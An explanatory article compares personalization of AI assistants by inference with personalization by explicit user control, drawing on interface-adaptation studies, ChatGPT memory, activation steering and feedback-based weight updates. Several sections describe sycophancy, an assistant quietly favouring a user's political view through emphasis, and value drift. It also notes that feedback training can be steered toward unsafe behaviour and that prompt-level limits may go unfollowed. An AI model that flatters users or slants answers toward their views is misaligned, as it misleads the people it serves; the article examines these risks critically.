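# Should AI assistants adapt to users by inference or by explicit user control?

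## What is the difference between an assistant that infers and one that is told?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Most current assistants run on a language model, a system that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Before each answer, the model reads its context, which consists of the user's request, the conversation so far, and anything else the developer's software adds. Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get different answers if the software adds different information about each of them. Personalization means adapting an assistant to one person, whether through the context or by adjusting the model itself.

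The assistant can infer the information for this fitting from behaviour, such as the questions a person asks or the long answers they cut short, or the person can state it in an explicit setting. An explicit setting is a choice that the user makes on purpose and expects to persist, such as a standing instruction, a preset or a slider. A user profile is a description of the user that the model receives along with the request. Memory is information about the user that an assistant keeps and uses in later conversations. Profiles and memories can both hold inferred information, stated information or a mixture, so a product with a memory feature may use either kind.

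All personalization starts from an assistant's default behavior, which is the same for every user. Much of this behavior comes from training on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their picks. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well on those predictions.

### Who controls the change

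Researchers on user interfaces named these designs long before chatbots. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004), a study that timed people using software menus, separates static interfaces, which stay the same during use, from those that change. It classifies the changing ones by who controls the change, regardless of how clever the software is or how much it changes. The system has control in an adaptive interface, the user has control in an adaptable one, and the two share control in a mixed-initiative one. *Contextual Adaptation of User Interfaces*, a later survey by Calvary and Sahraoui, keeps the same division but uses "personalisation" more narrowly, for adaptation by the system from data about the user.

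Suppose a user likes short answers and firmly supports rent control, a legal limit on rents. The four designs treat these two facts differently.

| Design | Who controls the change | The liking for short answers | The support for rent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody | Answers keep the default length unless the user asks for brevity each time | Questions about housing get the answers that everyone gets |
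| Adaptive | The system | After the user has cut several answers short, the system shortens later ones unasked | The system infers the view from earlier questions and may start to favour arguments that suit it |
| Adaptable | The user | The user writes "answer briefly" in the settings, once | The view has no effect unless the user enters it, along with what the assistant should do about it |
| Mixed-initiative | User and system | The system proposes shorter answers and the user accepts or declines | The system asks whether to use the view, and how |

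An assistant that knows a user prefers brief answers knows almost all it needs to act on that preference. Knowing a user's political view is different, because users with the same view may want opposite things. One supporter of rent control may want help writing a leaflet, while another wants the strongest case against the policy before a public meeting. A user who states the view can state the purpose in the same sentence, but an assistant that inferred the view from old questions still has to guess the purpose.

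### Who estimates and who authorises

Controlling a change involves both estimating what the user wants and authorising the assistant to act on that estimate, two jobs that people often conflate. Jameson (2003), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, separates acquiring a model of the user from applying it, and describes a keyboard aid that divides the two jobs between software and user. Some people with physical impairments often press the same key twice by accident. The aid detects this from their ordinary typing and computes how long the keyboard should ignore a second press. The user then decides whether to apply that setting. Without the aid, the user might not know that the setting exists, and would have to find the right value by trial and error.

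*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an agent for email and meeting invitations that gave the user finer control. The agent stored each situation together with what the user did in it. In a new situation, it predicted an action from the most similar stored cases and computed a confidence level, which was higher when those cases agreed with one another and closely resembled the new one. Above a "tell-me" threshold the agent suggested the action, and above a higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking. The agent did all the estimating, but the user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action and could demand more confidence for anything hard to undo. In a chatbot built this way, the supporter of rent control could let the system shorten answers on slight evidence but set the "do-it" threshold for politics too high for it ever to act without asking.

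Microsoft's Office 2000 menus, which promoted the commands a person used and hid the rest, gave users far less control. According to Findlater and McGrenere, users could switch the adaptation off or erase the data behind it, but could not see or correct the system's model of them. The difference matters for user agency, the user's actual power to shape what a system does, which people can lack even when they feel in control.

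Other schemes divide the process into more stages. In *Towards an Extended Model of User Interface Adaptation*, López-Jaquero, Vanderdonckt and colleagues start from a survey by Dieterich that split adaptation into initiative, proposal, decision and execution, with the user or the system responsible for each. They allow a third party to be responsible for a stage too. For a commercial assistant, the developer is one such party. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, contains some root-level rules and other, weaker defaults that users or developers can override. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI presents customization as a freedom within those boundaries and also wants its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. An explicit setting therefore gives the user authority only over what the developer has left open.

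### What may change

The question involves both who controls the adaptation and what the assistant adapts. An assistant can adapt to facts about the user, such as whether they rent a flat and already know the local housing law. It can adapt how it answers, including the length, tone, format and amount of explanation. It can also adapt the judgements or values it expresses, such as whether it calls rent control a good policy.

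The last of these can lead to sycophancy, which is agreeing with, flattering or mirroring the user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, since the user may be right. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, OpenAI wanted future models to act as a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". Preferences about manner can also affect judgement. A two-sentence answer about rent control has little room for the counterargument, so a harmless preference for brevity can remove a qualification the user needed.

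Over months, repeated adaptation might produce value drift, a term with two senses. In the first, the user's values change gradually without the user choosing it. For example, the supporter of rent control grows more rigid, or loses interest in the cause, through daily conversation. In the second, the values the assistant shows towards that user change. For example, an assistant that used to present both sides starts to treat the user's side as something they both accept.

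Designs can be compared on accuracy, which is how often an adaptation matches what the user needs at that moment, and on predictability, which is how easily the user can foresee what the system will do. A system that picks the right length nine times in ten is accurate, but its user may not know when it will get the length wrong. A standing instruction to "answer briefly" has a predictable effect, but it is wrong when the user needs a tenancy contract explained clause by clause.

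### Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the choice twice, in January at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference and in March at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects in quick, reversible steps and see each effect at once. His example was FilmFinder, which showed about 1,500 films as coloured points that users narrowed down with sliders for length, year and popularity. He set out his case against adaptation more fully in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*. He argued that when a system makes a surprising change, users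 must stop to see what has happened, and may grow anxious because they cannot foresee the next change or restore the previous state. Asking permission first helps, but the question interrupts their work. He doubted that software could easily determine what people intend, and saw little empirical evidence that models of the user did any good. His alternative was a richer control panel. His underlying concern was responsibility, since people can answer for what a computer does on their behalf if they understood beforehand what it would do.

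Maes thought users needed help because computers now gave them access to a vast, constantly changing network, new owners had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. In a statement for the March meeting, printed in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she argued that "direct manipulation will have to give way to some form of delegation". Her agents would learn a person's habits and interests, follow them as they changed, and take the initiative. She told the audience that even a perfect interface for repairing an engine would not make her want to repair her own car.

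She also did not think that written instructions solved the problem. She and Kozierok had pointed out that users who write their own rules must notice that a rule would help, take the trouble to create it, express it in an abstract language, and revise it whenever their habits change. The objection is weaker for a chatbot, which accepts rules in plain English, but users must still notice when a rule would help and revise it as their habits change.

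Maes and Shneiderman each made concessions. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, and said that users must understand what an agent does and never feel out of control. She also limited her claim to cases where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting an uninteresting web page. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that adaptation could be useful behind the interface, as in a car engine that adjusts to temperature while the pedal works as it always has. Maes thought they disagreed partly because he had in mind professionals with well-organized data, while she had in mind untrained people on the Web.

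Neither had a direct comparison to settle the point, and Shneiderman ended by calling for studies of real users. Seven years later, Findlater and McGrenere still knew of no experiment that had compared the efficiency of the two approaches, so they ran one.

The compromise that the two reached fits a language assistant poorly. An engine can adapt out of sight because the driver deals only with the pedal, but a chatbot's answer is both what adapts and what the user deals with, so very little of the adaptation happens behind the interface. Maes's limit on the seriousness of errors still separates the two halves of the running example. If the assistant guesses wrong about length, the user only has to ask again, but a wrong guess about how to treat someone's politics may do more harm, and the person may never find out.

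### The case for learned preferences

Maes's position has a recent counterpart for language models. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of the people who compare answers prefer directness and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, training on the pooled comparisons favours directness, and the 40 per cent always get the style they like less. If people split 60/40 on three independent traits, only about 22 per cent would be in the majority on all three. Gârbacea adds that the people who supply the comparisons are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, while the models serve people everywhere. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in voting theory that no method of combining individual rankings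 can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but uses it only as motivation and concedes that its formal conditions do not carry over to this kind of training.

The remedy is to learn what each person prefers. A developer can store a small set of adjustments to the model for each user, or split the score used in training into a shared and a personal part. The simplest method is to put the person's preferences and past interactions in the context, which leaves the model unchanged. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized output. These gains are evidence of a closer fit to the individual, but they don't show whether a closer fit is good for the supporter of rent control.

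Most of this is an argument against the static design, and it supports explicit settings as well as it supports inference. Someone in the 40 per cent could ask for caveats. Maes's earlier point about effort favours inference in particular, because a system that learns preferences spares people from stating them repeatedly. One objection to inference is that preferences are unstable and that what people say often contradicts what they do. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as the depth of information wanted, should vary with the situation, and that a good system would model the two kinds differently. A liking for short answers belongs to both kinds, which suggests that they may be hard to tell apart from behaviour.

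Gârbacea would let assistants personalize style, tone, length and level of expertise, but wants safeguards such as transparency and user control for value-laden topics. In Gârbacea's view, factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone, whatever a user prefers. People should also be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and to state preferences that override inferred ones. Gârbacea advocates learned preferences but, like Shneiderman, gives users the final authority.

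The boundary is hardest to maintain for emphasis, which Gârbacea groups with style and tone among the things that mainly affect the user alone. An answer about rent control can favour the user's view by opening with the tenants who kept their homes and leaving the effects on new construction to the last line, even if every sentence in it is true.

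## How do assistants infer preferences, and what can users set?

Software can apply what a system has learned about a user in three ways. It can add text to the language model's context, add numbers to the model's internal calculations as it writes, or change the model itself. Each method works for both stated and inferred preferences, but they differ in what the user can change afterwards. A supporter of rent control who finds a sentence about their politics in a profile can correct or delete it, whereas a preference spread over millions of numbers has no single entry to edit.

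### Text in the context

A program keeps notes about the user outside the model. When a request arrives, the program selects the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context. The other notes don't affect the answer. Because the notes are in ordinary language, users can read, correct and delete them if the developer allows it.

A stored note about a user may still be the model's guess, even if the user can read it. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, some for assistants and some for AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner). The companions stored the model's inferences about the user and the relationship more often than the assistants did. Unless the software labels the source of a note such as "prefers short answers", users can't tell from the note whether they said it or the model inferred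 it.

ChatGPT's memory has moved in steps from notes that users dictate to notes that the system composes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current system on 4 June 2026, describes this history. The feature began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, although it could also save a detail unasked. In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of "dreaming", a background process that composes memories from past chats without any request. That version supplemented the list because it did not work well enough alone.

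The June 2026 version works on its own, writing a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel and updating it in the background, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI released it first to paying subscribers in the United States. A roughly fivefold cut in the computing needed to serve free users made it practical to offer them the feature too.

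The company's main complaints about the saved list were that it missed whatever the user had not thought to save and that its entries went out of date. Someone who had once asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore could still get Singapore restaurants after flying home. The new system is meant to rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Both complaints match objections Maes and Kozierok had raised to user-written rules.

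OpenAI tested memory against three goals: recalling facts the user has mentioned, following the user's preferences, and allowing for the passage of time. In a recall test, the answer succeeds if it correctly uses a fact about the user that the prompt requires. In a preference test, a user who once mentioned being vegetarian might ask for help with meal planning. The Decoder reports that success on recall rose from 41.5 per cent with the 2024 list to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. Success on preferences rose from 31.4 per cent in 2024 to 71.3 per cent in 2026, and razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* gives 55.3 per cent for 2025. Success on questions where time matters rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026.

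These are a company's tests of its own product, and if the underlying language model also improved over those years, some of the gain came from the model. The latest system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. The tests measure only accuracy, not whether users can foresee which details will appear in an answer. They reward using a memory, and give credit for leaving one out only when the user has asked ChatGPT to stop mentioning it.

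In one of the company's examples, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. The personalized answer uses details from the user's profile that weren't in the request. It builds the plan around wildlife photography, ranks the city's open-air food centres lower because the user dislikes cramped seating, and calls the user's need for air conditioning "unusually strict". The answer gives its reasons, so a user who has come to like food centres can object. An answer about rent control that opened with the arguments the user already accepts might not explain that choice.

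Users can inspect the new profile through a page called the memory summary, but the summary is incomplete. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, describes it as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources the page does not display individually. A "Sources" list may also appear below an answer and link to a past chat, file or email that contributed to it, but this list may not show every factor either. Users could go through the older saved list entry by entry. The change to dreaming therefore improved accuracy but made the profile somewhat harder to inspect.

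### Numbers added to the activations

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it runs the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that encodes the text so far in a form the next layer can use. Activation steering adds a second list to the first while the model writes:

h′ = h + d · v

In this formula, h is the list of activations at one chosen layer. The steering vector v is a list of the same length that represents a property such as brevity, and the number d sets the strength of the steering. The model continues its calculation with the result, h′. For example, if h were (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v were (1, 0, −2) and d were 0.1, then h′ would be (0.3, −1.0, 0.3). Real lists have thousands of entries. Setting d to zero has no effect, and a negative d steers the answer away from the property.

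Developers often compute v from labelled examples. They run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one trait, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences. If they then let the user set d with a slider, as some experimental chatbots do, the design is adaptable.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same addition adaptively, inferring v from a person's past requests for revision. Suppose a user asks about rent control, gets a long answer and replies "make it shorter". The software averages the activations over the whole first answer, then subtracts this average from the one for the answer the user ends up with after giving feedback. The difference reflects the wish for brevity, but also anything else that changed, such as the subtopic. The software therefore averages the differences from many conversations to get v. Changes peculiar to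 one conversation should mostly cancel out, while changes the user repeatedly requests should remain. The software adds v whenever that user asks something new. It never writes a description of the user or puts the old chats in the context.

Wang and colleagues first tested whether a vector could encode a preference. They used PrefEval, a benchmark that presents a preference, follows it with a long, unrelated conversation, and then asks a question to which the preference applies. Steering at a strength of 0.05 raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that followed the preference from 68.8 to 76.4 per cent. Both weaker and stronger steering did slightly worse.

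The main test used 40 simulated users. For each one, a language model was given a real person's public LinkedIn profile and played that person in 60 conversations with an assistant that had no access to the profile. Another model was then given the same profile and compared answers on ten new topics, without being told which answers were steered. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. At the best setting, steering raised Qwen3-8B from 1364 to 1605 and the larger Qwen3-32B from 1342 to 1592. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of that size means steered answers would beat unsteered ones in about four comparisons out of five.

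It is less clear how much of this gain comes from personalization. Reversing the vector's sign lowered the ratings by about 240 and 282 points, so its direction matters. But for five users who were also given other people's vectors, their own vectors scored only 32 to 105 points higher, depending on the model and the setting. Much of the improvement probably came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted, which a better default could give everyone.

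No real users took part, either. The LinkedIn profiles contained careers and biographies but didn't say how people liked their answers. The vectors therefore recovered preferences that a language model had made up to suit a career.

Users cannot read a steering vector of this kind because it is an unlabeled list of numbers. They also cannot correct one part of it, because a single vector blends everything they have asked for, such as shorter answers and fewer tables. Wang and colleagues concede that one vector has limited capacity for conditional preferences, such as short answers except for contracts. Deletion is much easier, since dropping v restores the original model exactly. However, a provider that kept the old chats could compute v again. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and a new version of the model may need a new vector.

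### Changed weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns any context into an answer. Changing them alters every later answer without adding anything to the context. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which changes the weights using only what the user writes next.

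The method relies on the fact that a model often does better once it has the user's reaction. After the user replies, the software gives the same model the earlier conversation again, this time with the reply included as a hint, and calculates how probable each token of the original answer has become. For each token it then computes

A = log (q / p)

where p is the probability of the token without the reply and q is its probability with the reply. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely in future and tokens with a negative A less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. If the complaint cuts the probability of an unwanted word from 0.5 to 0.05, A is about −2.3, and training pushes that word down. When the reply has nothing to do with the answer, as when a user follows an email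 draft with a multiplication problem, A stays close to zero and the model barely changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first trained several models on 14,000 real conversations filtered for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all the main benchmarks, for example from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on an instruction-following test. The gains were smaller with unfiltered conversations, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. This training pooled many people's replies, so it improved the default model everyone gets but did not adapt it to individual users.

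The personalization experiments used simulated users. One preferred concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85 per cent of comparisons, and after 200 exchanges in over 95 per cent. In another run, the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. In a third, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 exchanges and retained the earlier ones.

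The adapted model also matched, and sometimes outperformed, a model given a full description of the user in its prompt. This favours inference over explicit settings, which supply roughly what a written description does. But the evidence is thin, because the same model played the user and judged the summaries. A consistent simulated user also gives clearer feedback than a person who wants short answers on some days and long ones on others.

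Users have the least access to preferences stored as changed weights, because there is no entry to read and no single number that represents a preference for short answers. They can correct the behaviour by reacting differently, as the flipped preference showed, but they can't see what remains of the old preference. The provider can delete a user's adjustments if they are stored separately, as in one of the designs that Gârbacea describes, but can't easily remove them from a shared model. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that SDPO does not distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer a model toward unsafe behaviour.

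Ordinary ChatGPT conversations can also affect a model's weights, but through training on data pooled from many users. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" in settings. By default, it does not train on this content from business, enterprise and education accounts.

### What a ChatGPT user can set

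Most of ChatGPT's personalization controls determine what text the model receives. OpenAI's help page listed the following controls in late October 2026, although the availability of some depends on the user's plan, region or workplace.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Hold the user's own guidance on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond | Memories that ChatGPT draws from chats and other sources |
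| Correction in the memory summary | Changes or adds to what the summary contains | The chats, files or emails behind the old version |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces later references to a piece of information | The information's original source |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the remembered information in the summary and stops memory | Past chats |
| Older saved-memories mode | Brings back a list of separate entries | Chat history |
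| Project-only memory | Limits chats in a project to one another's content | Memory in chats outside the project |
| Unpersonalized temporary chat | Ignores memories and custom instructions, and creates no new memories | Memories for use in other chats |

Custom instructions are the closest to a purely explicit setting, because the user writes them and decides when to change them. The memory summary is loosely mixed-initiative, because the system writes it and the user can then revise it. The summary takes effect without the user's approval, so a wrong inference can affect answers until the user finds and corrects it.

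Turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves past chats in the user's history, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. OpenAI says it may also use context for limited safety and security purposes in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off or the chat is temporary. It treats these uses as separate from personalization. Users who want a temporary chat without personalization must choose that option before the chat starts and can't change it afterwards. If they later save the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that memory can use.

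Deleting a single fact takes more work. Suppose the supporter of rent control wants ChatGPT never to bring up the subject again. The user has to remove the fact from every place it is stored, which may include a saved memory, the chat where the user first mentioned it, an archived chat, an uploaded file and a connected app such as Gmail. Deleting a saved memory leaves the chat it came from, and the memory may remain if the user deletes only the chat. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If the fact came from an email, another person may have written it.

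Memory can also affect an answer before the model starts to write it. ChatGPT may use remembered details to write web searches, and OpenAI gives location and diet as examples. This is useful when the user is looking for a restaurant. But if a search about housing policy reflected the user's politics, it would change the evidence behind the answer as well as the wording, and the user would have to check the search to notice.

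### When an instruction and a memory conflict

Suppose a user's custom instructions ask for both sides of every political question, while the profile suggests that they want arguments for rent control. OpenAI describes custom instructions as direct guidance from the user and memory as something that develops across conversations. But it also counts custom instructions among the material that memory can draw on, and its help page gives no rule for which should take priority. Unless the software contains a rule like Gârbacea's, which puts stated preferences first, the outcome depends on how the model weighs the two, and it could differ from one question to the next.

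Feng and colleagues found a related weakness in the open-source projects. Whether a limit on an agent held depended on whether program code or a prompt enforced it. Code can block an action, but a prompt is only a request that the model might not follow. They read the code without running it and did not study commercial products, but the distinction helps explain the ChatGPT controls. An unpersonalized chat keeps the profile out of the conversation, so no memory can override the user's request. "Don't mention this again" is weaker, since OpenAI says only that it reduces later references. A user can write "ignore my political views unless I ask" into the custom instructions, but that too is a request to the model.

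The conflict would be harder to detect with a steering vector. The software keeps adding v while the model writes, whatever the user requests. If v shortens responses, a user who typed "explain this tenancy contract in full" might get too short an explanation and find nothing in the conversation that caused it or that they could correct.

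## Do menus that adapt beat menus that users arrange?

Most direct comparisons of system-controlled and user-controlled adaptation used software menus, because an experimenter can tell people which item to find and time how long they take. Witten, Greenberg and Cleary (1983), in *Personalizable Directories*, described a large telephone directory that people searched through a series of menus. The software modelled each person's use to reduce the average number of selections needed to reach an entry. Greenberg and Witten (1985), in *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces*, tested the idea and found that people were faster with a directory that shortened the path to names they looked up often than with one that stayed the same. They took this as evidence against blanket objections to modelling users, but warned that their example was highly constrained and might not generalize. They did not test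 a directory that users could arrange themselves.

### Three menus and the same 200 selections

Findlater and McGrenere compared three versions of a split menu, in which a top section holds up to four items and the rest stay below in their usual order. In the static version, the researchers chose the top items, which never changed. In the adaptive version, the software kept updating them. In the adaptable version, the top section started empty and users moved items into it with arrow buttons.

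The adaptive menu reserved two of its four places for frequently used items and two for recently used ones. When someone chose an item from the lower section, it moved up into a recency place and another item had to leave. The software compared the recency item that had gone unused longest with the frequency item that had the fewest selections, and removed whichever the person had selected less often. Suppose the frequency places hold Paris (12 selections) and Rome (5), while the recency places hold Lima, which the person has just used, and Oslo (6), which they haven't used lately. If the person picks Cairo, Rome drops out because it has fewer selections than Oslo. Oslo becomes a frequency item and Cairo takes Oslo's recency place. Findlater and McGrenere wanted the rule to be as predictable as possible, but few users could have worked it out from watching the menu.

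The task was based on 20 weeks of an office assistant's menu selections in Microsoft Word. The researchers renamed the menus and items so that familiarity with Word would not affect the times. For example, "New" in the File menu became "Paris" in a Cities menu. Each of 27 students followed prompts to select 200 items, took a short break, and repeated the same 200. They did this with all three menus, with different names each time. They could arrange the adaptable menu only during the break. A red cross marked each wrong selection, and students had to correct it before going on, so the times include time spent on errors.

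| Menu | First run, all 27 people | Second run, all 27 | Second run, the 22 who customized properly | People who preferred it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327.2 s | 306.5 s | 301.8 s | 4 |
| Adaptable | 410.7 s (not yet arranged) | 318.8 s | 300.7 s | 15 |
| Adaptive | 354.2 s | 331.6 s | 326.9 s | 8 |

The second run is the main comparison because everyone had been able to arrange the adaptable menu by then. The static menu was 21 to 29 seconds faster than the adaptive one, depending on the order in which people used the three menus. Order mattered much more for the adaptable menu. People who used it after at least one other menu were 27 to 29 seconds faster with it than with the adaptive menu, and about as fast as with the static one. People who used it first were 42 seconds slower with it than with the static menu, and no faster than with the adaptive one.

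Five people account for this difference. Three did not customize at all, and two filled the top section of only one of the three menus, partly or wholly with items the task never used. Four of the five had started with the adaptable menu. Findlater and McGrenere suggest that people who had already used a menu with the common items at the top could see what they would gain by arranging their own. Moving an item took one click, so difficult controls can't have been the main obstacle.

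The static menu was unusually hard to beat because the researchers knew the 200 selections in advance and put the four most frequent items at the top. A software company could not do this for a user it knows nothing about. A more realistic static menu would have no shortcuts, like the adaptable menu in its first run, before anyone had arranged it. That run took 56 seconds longer than the first run with the adaptive menu.

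However, the adaptive menu also benefited from the researchers' foresight, since it started with the same four items as the static one. This helped it against the ordinary menu but left it little room to beat the static one, because those four items were already the most useful overall. It could improve on them only when the person used some other item several times in a short period. The experiment therefore tested the harm of rearranging a good menu more than the benefit of repairing a poor one.

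People's preferences only partly matched their speed with each menu. Fifteen people preferred the adaptable menu, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. The adaptable menu's lead was statistically significant over the static menu but not over the adaptive one. Fifteen people found the adaptive menu most frustrating, compared with ten for the static menu and one for the adaptable. Six complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent, while others liked its speed "before you know where things are really". Sixteen people thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu, although it was never significantly faster than the static one. Findlater and McGrenere could not explain this, but it suggests that people who arrange an interface themselves may overestimate how much time they save.

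### When arranging a menu pays

These times leave out the work of customizing, which took 142 seconds on average. Among the 22 people who customized properly, the adaptable menu saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive one. The number of selections needed to recover the time is

n = 200 × (time spent customizing ÷ time saved per 200 selections)

which gives 200 × (142 ÷ 26), or roughly 1,100 selections. The researchers equated 200 selections with about four weeks of the office assistant's work in those three menus, so the assistant would have needed about five months to break even.

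The estimate is rough because the two figures describe different groups. The 142 seconds is an average for all 27 people, including the three who did not customize, while the 26 seconds comes only from the 22 who customized properly. Those 22 probably took longer than 142 seconds, which would make the break-even point later. The participants had also just practised the exact sequence they were about to repeat. In an office, the work might change within five months.

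The answer also depends on the alternative, because users recover the time they spend customizing much sooner if they would otherwise have an ordinary menu. The 22 people were about 102 seconds faster after arranging their menus than before. Practice explains perhaps 24 seconds of that, judging by how much they improved with the other two menus. If customizing saved the remaining 78 seconds, they would recover their setup time after about 360 selections, or less than two months of the assistant's work.

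Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004), in *What Role Can Adaptive Support Play in an Adaptable System?*, studied the same trade-off by simulation. They used GOMS, a technique that breaks a task into small actions, such as finding a menu heading or clicking the mouse, and adds up a standard time for each. They simulated a version of Word with a Full Interface, which had every function, and a Personal Interface, which had only the functions the user had added. Users could switch between the two with one click. The simulated users wrote either letters, which required 14 uses of the menus and toolbars, or reports, which required 66. Novices read every item in a menu, at one second each, while the most expert users took the same time to find an item however long the menu was.

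In most cases, the time saved by customizing exceeded the time spent on it within 20 repetitions of the task. This happened sooner for reports than for letters, and sooner for novices than for experts, because unneeded items slow novices down the most. Customizing in advance was also faster. A novice letter-writer needed 144 seconds to add all the necessary functions before starting, but 296 seconds to add them one at a time as needed.

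Adding too many functions to the Personal Interface could take more time than it saved. According to the simulation, a novice who writes 20 reports and makes one table would save 23 minutes by leaving the table functions out of the Personal Interface and switching to the Full Interface for the table. The most expert user would save about one minute.

These are best-case figures for customizing, because the simulated users knew exactly which functions they would need and the model left out the time people spend deciding what to add. Bunt and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also point out that real novices, who have the most to gain from a well-chosen menu, are the least able to predict what should go in it.

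### Six weeks with Word

*An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software* (McGrenere, Baecker and Booth, 2002) reports an earlier study of this two-interface version of Word, in which 20 experienced Word users did their own work with it for four weeks. The Personal Interface started with only six functions. Participants then spent two weeks with standard Word 2000 and its adaptive menus. Half the participants were "feature-keen", meaning they liked software with many functions, and half were "feature-shy".

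Most participants made good use of the customization. Of the 19 with complete usage records, 14 spent at least half their word-processing time in the Personal Interface. Those 14 had added to it every function they used on at least half of the days they worked. At the end, 13 of the 20 participants ranked the adaptable version above both Word 2000 with adaptive menus and Word 2000 without them. Participants also rated it easier to navigate and felt better able to learn what the software offered.

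Ratings of control and satisfaction were more mixed. Feature-shy participants felt more in control after a month with the adaptable version than before, but feature-keen participants did not. Both groups felt less in control after going back to Word 2000, though their satisfaction did not change significantly. Six of the seven people who did not rank the adaptable version first had given up on personalizing, frustrated by the time it took.

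When the researchers asked participants how Word's adaptive menus worked, seven of the 20 did not know that the menus were adapting to them, and six of those seven were feature-shy. Only two feature-shy participants ranked the adaptive menus above ordinary full menus, compared with seven feature-keen ones. McGrenere and colleagues think that not knowing about the adaptation contributed to the dissatisfaction. But feature-shy participants may have had other reasons to dislike the adaptive menus, such as having to open a second, longer list to find a hidden command.

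The field study avoids the artificial task of the menu experiment, but it is weaker evidence about whether users or software should control changes to the interface. The researchers did not time anyone's work, and everyone used the versions in the same order. The adaptable version also had a much smaller interface, so its advantage may have come from showing fewer functions as well as from letting people choose them. Bunt and colleagues, who included McGrenere, later wrote that the results could not show that adaptable interfaces are always superior, partly because Microsoft's adaptive menus were known to be unpredictable.

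The fuller report of the project, *A Field Evaluation of an Adaptable Two-Interface Design for Feature-Rich Software* (2007), compares the design only with that "particular" adaptive system. It also identifies an advantage that speed tests would miss. People could personalize in different ways, while Word's adaptive menus applied one strategy to everybody. Of the 13 who preferred the adaptable version, six added everything they would ever use to the Personal Interface and then stayed there. The other seven kept only their regular functions there and switched to the Full Interface for the rest.

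### A library catalogue where the adaptive version won

The clearest result in the other direction comes from Frias-Martinez, Chen and Liu, in *Evaluation of a Personalized Digital Library based on Cognitive Styles*. They asked 60 people to find books and journals in two versions of a university library's online catalogue. People took 51.4 seconds per task with the adaptive version and 69.2 seconds with the adaptable one. They also needed fewer steps with the adaptive version, 4.1 compared with 5.1, and generally rated it higher.

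Unusually for an adaptive system, this version adapted to a test result rather than to how people used the catalogue. Each participant first took a test of cognitive style, a person's habitual way of processing information. The test classed people as field-independent if they tended to organize information for themselves, field-dependent if they relied more on structure that others provided, and intermediate if they fell in between. The software then removed the search options that people of the participant's type had seldom used in an earlier study. In the adaptable version, participants switched the options on and off themselves.

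| Cognitive style | People | Adaptive, per task | Adaptable, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-independent | 23 | 52.2 s | 58.1 s |
| Intermediate | 12 | 49.0 s | 53.4 s |
| Field-dependent | 25 | 53.1 s | 96.1 s |

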